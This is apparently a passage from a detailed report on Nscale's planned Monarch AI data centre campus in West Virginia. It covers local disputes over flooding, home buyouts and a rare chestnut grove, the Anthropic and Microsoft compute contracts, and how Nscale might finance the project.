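The neighbourhood flooded again during storms in September, when water and debris ran off the site onto adjoining land. Nscale told a local television station that it would pay for the damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Plans to Move Chestnut Grove* (2026), which summarises an article by the news site 404 Media. The order most likely came before these storms. If so, either Nscale had not finished the repairs or the new controls were still too small.

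Noise will be a longer-lasting concern, because the engines and cooling fans would run day and night. Nscale has promised to shield neighbours from the noise with earth banks and trees and by housing equipment indoors, according to *3 buildings, nearly 1,000 natural gas, diesel engines* (Ross, 2026). Nobody can test how well these measures work until the engines are running.

### The offer to buy homes

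By June, Nscale was offering to buy the 53 houses in Meadowlands Estates. Its site manager, Jason Bechtle, told Mountain Media that the company would value each house in three ways, take the highest result, add "a material premium" and pay the closing costs. He did not specify the premium. Nscale had no plans to demolish the houses and might use them for employees or contractors.

Ten owners had signed by early June. Sandy Dunn, the estate agent handling local contacts for Monarch, said she hadn't needed to knock on doors yet, but she expected to have to eventually. Bot Mutiny reported that some owners were resisting by October.

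The offer looks generous to anyone who already wanted to move, but less attractive to people who want to stay, because each sale could replace a long-time neighbour with a series of contractors. The programme also excludes another group of houses near the site, whose owners would have to find their own buyers.

### The chestnut grove

The campus includes the former Clements State Nursery, where a grove of American chestnuts covers a little over an acre. As many as four billion of these trees once grew in the eastern United States. A fungal blight, first noticed in New York in 1904, nearly wiped out the species within 40 years, according to *The Chestnut Grove Caught in the Middle* (Cole, 2026). Conservationists have been trying to breed resistant trees ever since.

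Growers planted the nursery's first chestnut orchard in the mid-1970s with nuts from large trees that had survived the blight. They used nuts from that orchard to start a second in the 1990s, according to The American Chestnut Foundation's *West Virginia News*. The trees are useful to breeders because they can live with the disease. Mark Double, a past president of the foundation's West Virginia chapter, told 404 Media that all the remaining trees are infected but that most have survived for 35 years.

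The American Chestnut Foundation's *Newsletter* (2026) estimates that the grove also supplies the "vast majority" of the nuts the chapter collects each autumn for seedlings, and that losing its 200 trees would make it much harder to supply members and public agencies. (Some reports say 15 to 20 trees, probably counting only those that showed the most promising resistance.) Some of the grove's offspring already grow elsewhere, including 50 trees from the nursery counted in a Tyler County orchard in 2025 (The American Chestnut Foundation, 2025). But seedlings inherit only half their genes from the mother tree, so they preserve the grove's resistance imperfectly. Grafting cuttings onto young trees would copy the originals exactly.

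The state closed the nursery in May 2021 and in 2023 signed an option allowing the campus's developer to buy the land. Commerce Secretary James Bailey assured the chapter in 2024 that the state would look after the chestnuts. But in April 2026 the chapter complained that neither his office nor the governor's had ever answered its questions about how the data centre would affect the trees. The chapter had so little direct information that it told its members NVIDIA now owned the property.

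In early October, social media posts warned that bulldozers were waiting and that the trees could be destroyed after 1 November. The warning quickly spread to local news sites, including Heritage Headlines, which published *Rare West Virginia Chestnuts Sit Near a Massive AI Data Center Plan* (2026). The rumour was probably false. Goldberry Grove, a local orchard, helped spread it but would not give 404 Media an on-the-record source for the date or the bulldozers. Nscale did not yet own the nursery, and a spokesperson said there was "never a plan to bulldoze the nursery or cut down the trees".

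Governor Patrick Morrisey responded on 10 October with a plan to move the trees. According to Jenkins (2026) in *Morrisey issues statement about tree preservation in Mason County*, Nscale would pay for the work. Arborists would supervise the move in late 2027, while the trees are dormant, and replant them elsewhere on the property, perhaps in an arboretum.

Five days later, Douglas (2026), in *Data Center Threatens Rare American Chestnut Orchard In W.Va*, still described the trees as due for removal. Amy Metheny, a forest pathologist with the chestnut foundation's state chapter, told a television station that "if the trees were moved they would die within two to five years."

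The governor's office replied that the state's Department of Agriculture says the trees would keep dying where they are, and that moving them with proper care might improve their health. It accepted that some would be lost. Nscale has cited an arborist's finding that the trees are in poor condition.

Metheny's view is more convincing on transplanting. Digging up a 30- to 50-year-old tree cuts away most of its roots, and these trees are already diseased. The state may be right that the grove will decline if nobody tends it, but the obvious remedy is to tend it where it stands. The one-acre grove takes up about 0.05% of the planned campus, so Nscale could probably build around it unless it lies in the way of a building. Collecting nuts and cuttings before late 2027 would preserve the trees' genes even if the trees are lost.

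### Supporters and opponents

Jim Butler, a Republican who represents Mason County in the House of Delegates, is one of the campus's main local supporters. He helped organise a community meeting on 7 April, where Nscale also presented donations to local services (Woods, 2026). He wanted people to hear "accurate information" about the project's benefits and to "address some of the misconceptions with the water usage and the noise". Nscale's energy chief, Daniel Shapiro, promised in April that the campus would be "transformative for West Virginia and the region", according to Mountain Media.

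A residents' group called We are Mason County objects mainly to turning farmland into an industrial site and to the effect on the environment, The American Chestnut Foundation reported in its April newsletter. Landowners also worry about power demand, water use, noise and their health. The worry about power demand has less basis than the others as long as the campus stays off the grid. The land is a real loss. Its 2,250 acres are under 1% of the county, but flat riverside ground is much scarcer than land in general.

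The most detailed criticism has come from outside the county. Morgan King, who runs the climate and energy programme at the West Virginia Citizen Action Group in Charleston, told Ross in May that she had "grave concerns" about the gas plant's effect on public health. She thought enough local pressure could change the project "in a positive way", and said it was "certainly not a done deal".

It is hard to tell whether more residents support or oppose the campus. The chestnut foundation's newsletter describes "local citizens" as opposed, but opponents of a project are more likely to organise than supporters. Many residents may both want the tax revenue and dislike the dust.

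Local people have not changed the campus's size, location or power source, and state law prevents the county from using zoning or noise rules to do so. Stormwater rules are a partial exception. In October, state regulators confirmed that local stormwater duties still apply at a data centre site (McElhinny, 2026, *As county officials navigate loss of local control at data center sites*). This may not help Mason County much, because the strongest local stormwater programmes are usually in more built-up areas, where federal rules require them.

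Residents have had more success with complaints and publicity. Their reports of dust and flooding brought inspectors to the site. The state then ordered repairs, and Nscale promised to pay for damage and offered to buy homes. In the chestnut campaign, the chapter's private inquiries went unanswered, but the governor published a plan for the trees within days of an alarming and probably false rumour spreading online.

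## Who has contracted to use the campus since March 2026?

Anthropic appears to be the only company that has signed a contract for computing at Monarch. It has taken one of the three planned buildings for six years, starting in late 2027. Microsoft reportedly withdrew from its letter of intent in the summer of 2026, but neither Microsoft nor Nscale has confirmed this. Nscale has not announced a customer for the other two buildings.

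### Anthropic's contract

On 26 August 2026 several news organisations reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic would pay about $45 billion for computing at Monarch. Nscale told Kobie that it could not confirm the details. According to Data Centre Review, Aker disclosed a contract of that size in a regulatory notice but did not name the customer. Rijo reported that the S-1 Nscale filed on 18 September named Anthropic and put the agreements at up to $44.6 billion. The two figures almost certainly describe the same deal, with the press rounding up.

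Anthropic gets 460 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems in the first building. At NVIDIA's maximum power rating for a rack, that is about 2,000 racks, or 146,000 GPUs. The price works out as follows:

$44.6 billion ÷ 6 years ÷ 460 MW ≈ $16.2 million per megawatt a year

This is about $5.80 an hour for each GPU, including its power, building and share of the network. Microsoft's contract at Narvik in Norway is worth $6.2 billion over five years for about 52,000 GB300 chips, or about $2.70 an hour for each chip. Anthropic is paying roughly twice as much per chip, but a Rubin chip does far more work than a GB300.

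Anthropic may be paying more elsewhere. *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (Channel Insider, 2026) reports that it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. Data Centre Review puts the capacity at more than 300 megawatts. If the payment covers only about 300 megawatts, the price is close to $50 million per megawatt a year, three times the Monarch rate. The comparison is rough because the SpaceX deal may well have grown since. Still, a customer would expect to pay less for computers that haven't been built than for ones it can use now.

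The $44.6 billion is the maximum total for four contracts, and the payments depend on Nscale delivering the capacity and keeping it available, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). Under one of the contracts, payment also depends on Anthropic accepting the capacity, which usually means the customer tests the computers before it starts paying.

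Each building at Monarch has four wings, so there may be one contract per wing, at about 115 megawatts each. That would suit a building that opens in stages. But this is a guess, and one contract has a special acceptance rule, which suggests that the four contracts are not identical.

Nscale describes its long-term contracts as "take-or-pay", meaning a customer pays for reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. This protects Nscale if Anthropic's demand falls after the computers are running, but not if Nscale fails to deliver them. Anthropic can end the Monarch contract if Nscale doesn't raise the money or doesn't bring the project into service on time, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026). Press accounts of the filing do not specify how late Nscale would have to be before Anthropic could end the contract.

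The right matters in practice because Nscale has had delays and other problems at earlier sites. *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre weeks before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale's main Norwegian site was six months behind schedule in October, with 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running. Anthropic's building at Monarch is about 15 times the size of that 30-megawatt site. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) mentions leaks in the cooling system, trouble with regulators and a fire at a Norwegian facility.

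Anthropic has spread its risk across many suppliers. *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that it has a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack besides the SpaceX deal, which is worth $45 billion in total. Channel Insider also reports a $10 billion contract with Volta in Norway and a 20-year, $9.1 billion contract with Riot Platforms. A late start at Monarch would therefore hurt Nscale much more than Anthropic. It would still matter to Anthropic, which tightened usage limits on some Claude services earlier in 2026 because it was short of computing capacity.

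The contract nearly doubled the value of Nscale's order book. Just before the news broke, Nscale had told prospective investors that it had about $51 billion of contracted revenue. That figure cannot have included Anthropic, a point Data Centre Review was unsure about, because Microsoft and Anthropic together account for $88.4 billion in the S-1. Of the $103.4 billion total at the end of August, Anthropic made up 43%, Microsoft 42% and everyone else 15%. Only $2.6 billion of the total was active, according to EconoTimes, so Nscale still had to deliver nearly all of the capacity behind these contracts.

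### Talks on a second contract

On 20 October EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and Nscale were discussing another computing deal. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* (2026) gave it the same value as the first.

The companies do not seem to have signed it by early December. Eastmoney's article of 4 December, which discusses Nscale's obligations to Anthropic in some detail, mentions only the original $44.6 billion contract. The talks may be continuing or may have failed.

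A second deal would fit well in Monarch's second building. At the first contract's rate, $45 billion over six years buys about 464 megawatts, almost exactly one building's capacity. But Nscale also had 700 megawatts of planned capacity to fill in Texas, which it was discussing with several large customers in the autumn. A new Anthropic contract could go there instead, or be split between the two sites.

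If Nscale signs a second contract of this size, Anthropic's share of its order book would rise to about 60%. Nscale already warns investors in its prospectus that much of its committed revenue comes from "a limited number of customers with large contracts", BNN Bloomberg reported. A second deal would increase that dependence, but it would also show that Anthropic was satisfied with progress on the first.

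### What happened to Microsoft's letter

Microsoft's letter of intent, for up to 1.35 gigawatts, has most likely lapsed. The evidence comes from unnamed sources, and neither Nscale nor Microsoft has published anything that confirms this or rules it out.

Bloomberg reported in August that Microsoft had withdrawn from the letter earlier in the summer, making room for Anthropic. Channel Insider and Data Centre Review repeat this, and *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same sequence of events. These three articles should not count as separate confirmations, because the first two rely on Bloomberg.

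Capelouto reported on 28 August, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Microsoft left during a review of its data centres and of how much it relied on power generated on site. Microsoft declined to comment.

The concern about on-site power would be specific to projects like Monarch, because the campus would depend entirely on its own gas engines. Microsoft might have worried about the emissions, cost or reliability of such plants. If the source is right, on-site power let Nscale promise an early start but also made the campus less attractive to Microsoft, its first prospective customer.

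Google was also in talks for the capacity that Anthropic took, according to the same source. Those talks ended after Google reviewed its computing needs and capital spending. Google's parent, Alphabet, had just raised its spending forecast for 2026 and reported negative free cash flow for the quarter, meaning it spent more than its business brought in. Google also runs its most advanced AI work on chips it designs, while Monarch would offer NVIDIA's.

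At least six companies have considered Monarch, counting Amazon, Meta and Fluidstack from earlier reports, and one has signed. This is good evidence of demand for large blocks of computing in 2027 and 2028, but weaker evidence that Nscale can fill the remaining buildings on terms as good as Anthropic's.

There are other possible outcomes for the letter, but each has less support.

Microsoft probably did not convert the letter of intent into a contract for Monarch. Its contracts in the S-1 total $43.8 billion, far too little to cover the whole letter at Anthropic's rate, though the totals alone don't rule out a small part. Microsoft signed those contracts between September 2025 and April 2026, according to EconoTimes, so at least one came after the March letter. The four sites announced in 2025 accounted for up to $24 billion, and the remaining $20 billion or so would pay for about 200 megawatts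 at Monarch. But Nscale still counted that money in September, after Microsoft had reportedly left the campus, so the later contracts are more likely to be for other sites.

Bloomberg reports that Microsoft left the letter of intent, which does not fit well with the possibility that it only reduced its plans for the campus. Capelouto's account leaves room for that possibility. He describes Microsoft and Google as competing for the lease that went to Anthropic, which covers only the first building, so Microsoft may have given up that building and could still take the others.

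**It is still unclear who has contracted to use the campus.** On 18 October, Dina wrote that Microsoft "has also signed a letter of intent" for the West Virginia campus, without mentioning that Microsoft had left. The statement is probably background from an earlier article, since Stanciuc had reported the departure on the same news site in August.

The uncertainty arises partly because Microsoft signed a letter of intent, which does not bind either side to a deal, so it could simply stop negotiating. A company that ends a binding contract usually has to give formal notice, and a supplier about to sell shares may have to disclose the termination. The S-1 has not publicly resolved the matter either. Press coverage of the filing and its November update has concentrated on the contracts Nscale has signed.

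### Microsoft's other decisions

Microsoft also turned down capacity at two other Nscale sites, in England and Texas. Neither decision shows what happened to the Monarch letter, because the sites and the reasons differ.

The site at Loughton, north-east of London, would have started with 50 megawatts and could have grown to 90, according to Wheatley. The Telegraph reported on 18 October 2026 that Microsoft had pulled out, and Microsoft confirmed it the next day. Officials had told Nscale not to expect grid power until the 2030s.

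Microsoft told the press that the decision "relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale. Nscale called the relationship "strong and long-term" and blamed a grid problem affecting all of London. It still plans to build at Loughton and is looking for another source of power.

The loss was small for Nscale. Subtracting the reported values of the other three 2025 sites from the reported total for all four leaves at most about $4 billion for Loughton, or about 9% of the value of Microsoft's contracts in the S-1. A person familiar with the matter also told AFP, in an article carried by BNN Bloomberg, that the site was only a small part of Microsoft's agreements.

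Monarch is meant to run without a grid connection, so the grid delay at Loughton is no reason to expect trouble at the West Virginia campus. If anything, the delay supports Nscale's argument for building its own power plant. But Loughton suggests that Microsoft will leave a project that falls years behind, even after signing more than a letter of intent. Monarch could also run late, for instance if the state is slow to approve the gas plant or the pipeline is not ready.

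The Texas site resembles Monarch more closely, because the 700-megawatt expansion that Microsoft declined there was also due to start in late 2027. Reuters and the Financial Times reported the refusal in November 2026, but Reuters' source said Microsoft had made the decision months before the S-1 filing in September.

The Financial Times estimated that the expansion might have been worth tens of billions of dollars to Nscale. Nscale has since withdrawn its statement that Microsoft had an option on the expansion. At the price Anthropic is paying for Monarch, 700 megawatts would bring in about $68 billion over six years.

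Microsoft's original Texas agreement continues. Although Microsoft did not want the expansion, Nscale (2026) closed loans of up to $1.85 billion at the end of August for its campus in Ward County, Texas, mainly to pay for GPUs and related equipment. The loans received investment-grade ratings, which means the rating agency considered default fairly unlikely.

Microsoft may have turned down both the Texas expansion and Monarch because it wanted less rented computing in 2028. The two projects would have totaled about 2 gigawatts and started at about the same time. But Microsoft could also have rejected Texas while it still preferred Monarch, or decided about each site separately. Knowing the order of the decisions would help distinguish these explanations, but it is not public. Microsoft reportedly decided on Monarch in the summer and on Texas at some point well before mid-September.

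The table compares what is known about the three decisions.

| Site | Capacity Microsoft gave up | Reported reason | Confirmed by Microsoft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton | 50 MW at first, up to 90 MW | No grid power until the 2030s | Yes |
| Texas expansion | 700 MW | None | No |
| Monarch | Up to 1,350 MW | Review of its data centres and on-site power | No |

The largest reported withdrawal is therefore one of the least well documented. Microsoft has publicly confirmed leaving only the smallest of the three projects.

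### How much of the first phase is left?

Microsoft's letter of intent covered the entire first phase, so Nscale could not use that phase to supply both Anthropic's contract and all the computing in the letter.

The calculations below are inferred from the announced capacities, because Nscale has not published how it would divide the campus between customers. Three equal buildings would have 450 megawatts each under the March figure of 1.35 gigawatts, or 460 megawatts each under the 1.38 gigawatts Nscale now lists. The second line assumes that Anthropic signs another contract of the same size and uses that capacity at Monarch.

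| Anthropic contracts at Monarch | Left of 1,350 MW | Left of 1,380 MW | Buildings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 890 MW | 920 MW | Two |
| Two | 430 MW | 460 MW | One |

If Microsoft came back, it could have at most about two thirds of the capacity in its letter of intent after one Anthropic contract, and about one third after two. It would also have to wait past late 2027, when Nscale had promised in March to provide its first computers. ServerNews' *Anthropic заплатит Nscale $45 млрд за аренду облачных ИИ-мощностей* (2026) reports that Anthropic has the first building and that the computers in the others will get power only in 2028.

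The planned gas plant could not supply both Microsoft's full amount and one Anthropic contract, which add up to 1.81 gigawatts of computing. The campus needs about 1.8 gigawatts of electricity for 1.35 gigawatts of computing. At that ratio, running all 864 engines at full power with none in reserve would produce 2.16 gigawatts of electricity, enough for about 1.62 gigawatts of computing.

Nscale would have to add more buildings. The next table assumes that each new building is like each of the first three, with 460 megawatts of computing and 288 engines. Each building's cost is a third of the $71 billion that Channel Insider gives for the whole first phase, $47 billion of which is for AI chips.

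| To serve Microsoft in full as well as | One Anthropic contract | Two Anthropic contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | 1,810 MW | 2,270 MW |
| Buildings needed | 4 | 5 |
| Extra engines | 288 | 576 |
| Total generating capacity | 2.9 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Extra cost | $24 billion | $47 billion |

These additions are well within the roughly 8 gigawatts that Nscale planned for 2031. The site probably has enough land too. Even if the first three buildings used all 1,100 acres in the air permit application, five buildings at the same density would need about 1,800 of the site's 2,250 acres.

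The gas supply is less certain. Five buildings would use nearly 0.6 billion cubic feet a day at peak load, near the lower end of what the planned pipeline could probably deliver.

Permits and equipment would take longer to arrange. Nscale would need another air permit, and the state was still reviewing the first application seven months after receiving it. At the pace of the first order, Caterpillar could deliver the engines for another building in about four months, but deliveries would start only once Nscale reached the front of the queue. Microsoft would probably not get its full 1.35 gigawatts before 2029, even if it signed a contract at the start of 2027.

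Nscale could also serve Microsoft from other sites, such as Texas. That would be reasonable if Microsoft only wanted more computing capacity, but it would not meet the terms of the letter of intent, which is about Monarch.

For now, empty buildings are a greater risk to Nscale than overbooking. If Microsoft has left and Anthropic does not sign another contract for Monarch, about 900 megawatts of the first phase has no customer. At Anthropic's rate, that capacity would earn $14 billion to $15 billion a year, twice as much as the building Nscale has already let. Nscale can wait to buy chips until it finds tenants, but it would already be paying for part of the power plant meant to supply the empty buildings.

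## Can Nscale finance the campus?

Nscale had not secured the money for Monarch by early December 2026. It needs at least $30 billion for Anthropic's building alone, more than five times its total debt, and it has postponed the share listing that would have helped it borrow. Anthropic's contract is probably valuable enough to support the loans if the building opens on time, but a year's delay could use up most of the profit.

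### A small company with very large contracts

Nscale's revenue is far smaller than the cost of the campus. In the S-1 it filed on 18 September 2026, Nscale reported revenue of $140.6 million for the first half of the year and a net loss of $1.02 billion. The table lists its main running costs, as Rijo reproduces them.

| Millions of dollars | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
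|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.4 | 33.0 | 140.6 |
| Cost of providing the service, before depreciation | 7.8 | 45.6 | 189.6 |
| Product and technology | 7.9 | 19.9 | 51.3 |

Nscale's revenue grew by 1,252% in a year (Holloway, 2026, *Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge*), but it started from almost nothing. The cost of running its services rose from 75 cents to about $1.35 per dollar of revenue, probably partly because Nscale has to pay for rent, power and staff at new sites before customers start paying.

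These running costs exceeded revenue by $100 million, which is only about a tenth of the loss. The other $920 million must have come from overheads, depreciation, interest and changes in the value of financial instruments.

At least half of the total loss was probably non-cash, meaning no money left the company for it during the period. This estimate assumes that chips cost $60,000 each and last five years, so the 25,000 in use at the end of August would account for about $150 million of depreciation in six months. Interest would come to about $275 million if Nscale had owed $5.5 billion throughout at 10%. That leaves about $500 million, which is a lot for ordinary overheads at a company this size.

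Much of the remainder probably comes from giving shares to staff and revaluing investments that later convert into shares. For example, Nscale raised $433 million through a SAFE before its March funding round. When a company's value rises, the shares it owes these investors become more valuable, and accounting rules can require it to record the increase as a loss.

Nscale's debt is a more pressing problem. The company reported $5.5 billion of debt in its November update to the filing. At 10%, the interest would be $550 million a year, about twice Nscale's annualized first-half revenue.

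Nscale had about 55 megawatts running at five sites at the end of August, and Anthropic's 460 megawatts would be more than eight times that. By November it had seven sites and twice as many chips in use, according to ServerNews. It counted 1.37 gigawatts as active or under contract. In August, before the Anthropic deal became public, The Next Web gave its capacity as 831 megawatts "today", but most of that must also have been under contract and not yet running. Anthropic's building accounts for most of the increase from 831 megawatts to 1.37 gigawatts.

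Nscale has $103.4 billion of contracts, but $2.6 billion of that was active in August. The contracts last 5.7 years on average, which implies revenue of about $18 billion a year once Nscale has delivered everything, The Energy Mag reported. That is more than 60 times its revenue rate in early 2026.

Nscale is also far behind the $1.5 billion revenue forecast for 2026 that The Information reported in March. To reach it, Nscale would need nearly ten times as much revenue in the second half of the year as in the first, and doubling the number of chips in November would fall far short of that.

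### Three figures for the cost

Published costs for Monarch range from $20 billion to $71 billion, mainly because the lower figure leaves out the computers.

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $20 billion | Land, buildings and power plant for the first phase | Nscale |
| About $71 billion | The same, plus $47 billion of AI chips | Press reports, August 2026 |
| At least $30 billion | Anthropic's building only | Press report, December 2026 |

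The first two figures agree fairly well. Without the chips, the $71 billion falls to $24 billion, which fits "more than $20 billion". Neither figure covers the expansion to 8 gigawatts, and both probably exclude Hope Gas's pipeline.

The third figure, from Eastmoney, is harder to reconcile with the others. A third of $71 billion is about $24 billion, but Nscale reportedly has to raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity for one of three similar buildings.

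More expensive computers could explain the difference. Servers are commonly said to cost $50 billion per gigawatt, so 460 megawatts of them would cost $23 billion. Adding a third of the cost of the land, buildings and power plant brings the total to about $30 billion. If all three buildings cost that much, the first phase would cost $90 billion. Alternatively, the first building may bear more than a third of the shared costs, since Nscale must prepare the site and bring in gas before any computers can run. The $30 billion may also include interest during construction.

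### How a neocloud pays for a campus

A neocloud can finance a project much larger than itself because lenders look mainly at the customer's ability to pay. Usually, the customer first signs a long contract to pay for a fixed amount of computing. The neocloud then places the contract and the chips in a subsidiary, which borrows most of the chips' purchase price. If the subsidiary stops repaying the loan, the lenders can take the chips and the customer's payments.

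Suppliers sometimes help by accepting payment after delivery or by guaranteeing some of the neocloud's obligations. The neocloud's shareholders provide the rest as equity, which takes the first losses, so lenders want enough of it to protect them if costs rise or the chips lose value. Once the computers are running, the customer's payments cover operating costs first, then interest and loan repayments, and shareholders get what remains.

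Nscale has already borrowed this way at smaller sites. In February 2026 it signed a $1.4 billion loan backed by GPUs in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the United Kingdom, mainly from the investment firms PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx (Nscale, 2026). The August loan of up to $1.85 billion for Texas is similar, as is a loan of up to $1.2 billion for Madison, North Carolina, which Nscale closed at the same time. All three are "delayed draw" loans, meaning the lenders commit the full amount at the start and Nscale takes the money in stages as it buys equipment. This way, Nscale doesn't pay full interest on money it isn't using yet.

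The Texas loan also shows that chip loans may not pay for everything. The $1.85 billion comes to about $18,000 for each of the 104,000 chips planned for the site, far less than the cost of such a chip and its share of the rack. Nscale must find the rest elsewhere, perhaps from shareholders, other lenders or advance payments by Microsoft. In its analysis of the S-1 in *What the Price Believes*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counts $19.2 billion of "customer cash to come", which may include such advance payments. If Anthropic paid some of its bill early, Nscale would need to borrow less for Monarch.

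Monarch is harder to finance than Texas. Microsoft, the Texas customer, has one of the highest credit ratings of any company, while Anthropic is much younger and depends heavily on continued demand for AI. Nscale also has to build a power plant at Monarch, whereas the site it rents in Texas already has a power supply. Anthropic's six-year contract ends long before the plant and buildings wear out, so lenders for those assets would have to believe that Anthropic will renew or that another customer will replace it.

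### What a year's delay would cost

A simple model shows how sensitive the Anthropic building's finances are to delay. Suppose the building costs $30 billion, and Nscale borrows $24 billion at 9% and raises the rest from shareholders. Anthropic pays Nscale $7.43 billion a year, from which Nscale repays the loan in six equal annual payments. Gas, staff and maintenance cost $0.5 billion a year. The loan terms and running costs are assumptions, since Nscale has not announced any financing.

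If the building opens a year late and Nscale has already spent all the money, the loan grows by $2.16 billion in unpaid interest.

| Billions of dollars | On time | One year late |
|---|---|---|
| Loan when repayment starts | 24.00 | 26.16 |
| Anthropic's annual payment | 7.43 | 7.43 |
| Annual running costs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Annual loan payment | 5.35 | 5.83 |
| Left for shareholders each year | 1.58 | 1.10 |
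| Left over six years | 9.50 | 6.61 |
| Gain after recovering the $6 billion | 3.50 | 0.61 |

The delay cuts the shareholders' gain by more than 80%, even though Anthropic eventually pays the full contract price. Shareholders also get their money a year later. The model leaves out the value of the buildings, power plant and old chips after six years, which could be considerable. It also leaves out compensation for late delivery, which could make the result worse.

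Nscale could limit the cost of a delay by buying the chips, its most expensive equipment, last. If it saw the delay coming and had spent only the $7 billion for the building and its share of the power plant, a year's interest on the borrowed part would be about $0.5 billion. Holding off on the chips would be much easier if NVIDIA let Nscale postpone deliveries.

Anthropic could also use its right to end the contract, which would be far worse for Nscale than a late start. In the late case above, a replacement customer paying 15% less would leave almost nothing for shareholders after the loan payments. At 20% less, the building's income would not cover the loan payments. Rental prices could easily fall that far if newer chips arrive before the building is finished.

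### The missing $30 billion

The Anthropic agreements had no committed financing when Nscale filed its S-1. They apparently still had none in early December, when Eastmoney described the $30 billion as money Nscale had to raise. The August loans are for Texas and North Carolina, so they do not help directly.

Since the filing, Nscale had by 25 September closed a $3.36 billion funding round led by the American hedge fund Third Point, slightly less than the $3.5 billion it had sought, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*. Another $1 billion from NVIDIA was still to come. If the round includes NVIDIA's $2.1 billion of convertible notes, the other investors contributed about $1.3 billion.

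The roughly $3 billion Nscale hoped to raise by listing its shares would bring the total to about $7.4 billion. Under the model's assumptions, that would cover the $6 billion of equity for Anthropic's building. But Nscale also needs money for its other sites, overheads and interest payments. In August it had also agreed to buy the software company Anyscale for about $1.65 billion, The Next Web reported, though it could pay part of that in shares.

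Nscale had said that its existing resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it disclosed that it would need more funding in 2027. Unnamed sources cited by Eastmoney say that its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the listing is complete.

A company building this quickly normally needs more money, and that does not mean Nscale is about to fail. But financing the campus is difficult because several parts of the project depend on each other. Lenders will probably want to see the air permit and enough equity before they commit $24 billion. Shareholders would pay more for a company that already had the loans. If the financing takes too long, Anthropic can cancel the contract that would support it.

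Nscale does not have to raise all the money at once. It could finance the power plant, the building and the chips separately, or sell a share of the campus to an infrastructure fund. It could also start with one of the four wings. A wing would cost about $7.5 billion, a quarter of $30 billion, but the first would be more expensive because it would include shared equipment.

### NVIDIA as supplier, shareholder and guarantor

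NVIDIA sells chips to Nscale, has committed about $3.1 billion to it in notes and shares, and guarantees Nscale's rent at the Texas site. Rijo reports that after the listing, NVIDIA would be the only holder of a special class of non-voting shares, so it could own more of Nscale without gaining more control over it.

NVIDIA guarantees up to $860.3 million of Nscale's rent at the Ward County site. Nscale leases the site from Ionic Digital, a bitcoin miner, for ten and a half years and about $1.95 billion in total, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*. If Nscale stopped paying during the first five years, Ionic could collect from NVIDIA. At the average rent of $186 million a year, the guarantee would cover about four years and seven months. NVIDIA's maximum loss is about $8,300 for each of the 104,000 chips planned for the site, well below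 the price of a chip.

Nscale would own the buildings at Monarch, so it would have no comparable landlord to reassure. NVIDIA could instead guarantee some of the construction loans, which would probably make them much easier to get, but neither company has announced such a guarantee.

Critics call deals like these circular financing. NVIDIA gives money to a customer, the customer uses it to buy NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA reports the sale as revenue. This can make demand for the chips look stronger than it would be if every buyer had to find its own money.

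Debt makes the effect larger. If lenders require 20% equity, NVIDIA's $3.1 billion could support $15.5 billion of spending. AI chips account for about two thirds of Monarch's cost, so at the same proportion roughly $10 billion of that spending would go on chips, many of them from NVIDIA.

If demand for AI computing fell sharply, NVIDIA could lose sales and the value of its investment and have to pay Nscale's rent at the same time. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel faced a similar problem around 2000, when many customers that had borrowed from them to buy their products went bankrupt.

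Defenders reply that this is ordinary supplier support. Aircraft and heavy machinery manufacturers have financed their customers for decades because they understand the equipment and can often resell it. NVIDIA gets shares and notes in return for its money, so it isn't simply refunding the price of its chips. Its $3.1 billion is less than 7% of the $47 billion that the chips for Monarch's first phase would cost. Lenders and other investors would have to provide most of the money, and they can refuse if they think the project is unsound.

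Whether outside customers will pay for the computing matters more than where the first few billion dollars came from. Nscale does fairly well on this test, because Microsoft and Anthropic account for 85% of its contract value. But NVIDIA agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so some of NVIDIA's money could reach Nscale through Anthropic's payments as well as directly. The supplier-support argument is convincing for Texas, where Microsoft is the customer, but weaker for Monarch.

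### The postponed listing

Nscale plans to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. It confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 17 February 2026, a month before the Monarch announcements. Nscale (2026) announced the public filing on 18 September. The filing left the number of shares and their price blank, as is usual at that stage. In August, Nscale was reportedly seeking a $3 billion IPO (Deutscher, 2026, *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO*).

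Nscale says it would use the money from the shares for "general corporate purposes", including data centre projects, technology and operating expenses, so buyers would not be paying specifically for Monarch.

By the autumn, the company and its prospective investors disagreed widely about its value.

| Valuation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $14.6 billion | March 2026 funding round |
| $35 billion | Press reports of the planned listing, September to November |
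| More than $30 billion | What management hoped for, according to a December report |
| $16–19 billion | What investors suggested, according to the same report |

On 10 November The Telegraph reported that Nscale executives were considering delaying the company's listing until 2027, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Coglianese, 2026, *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*). Shares in two other neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell sharply that month. On 3 December unnamed sources put the listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, although Eastmoney said the date could still change or even move forward.

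A March listing would give investors more information, because American rules would normally require Nscale to include audited accounts for all of 2026 by then. These would show how much revenue the chips it switched on in the autumn are bringing in.

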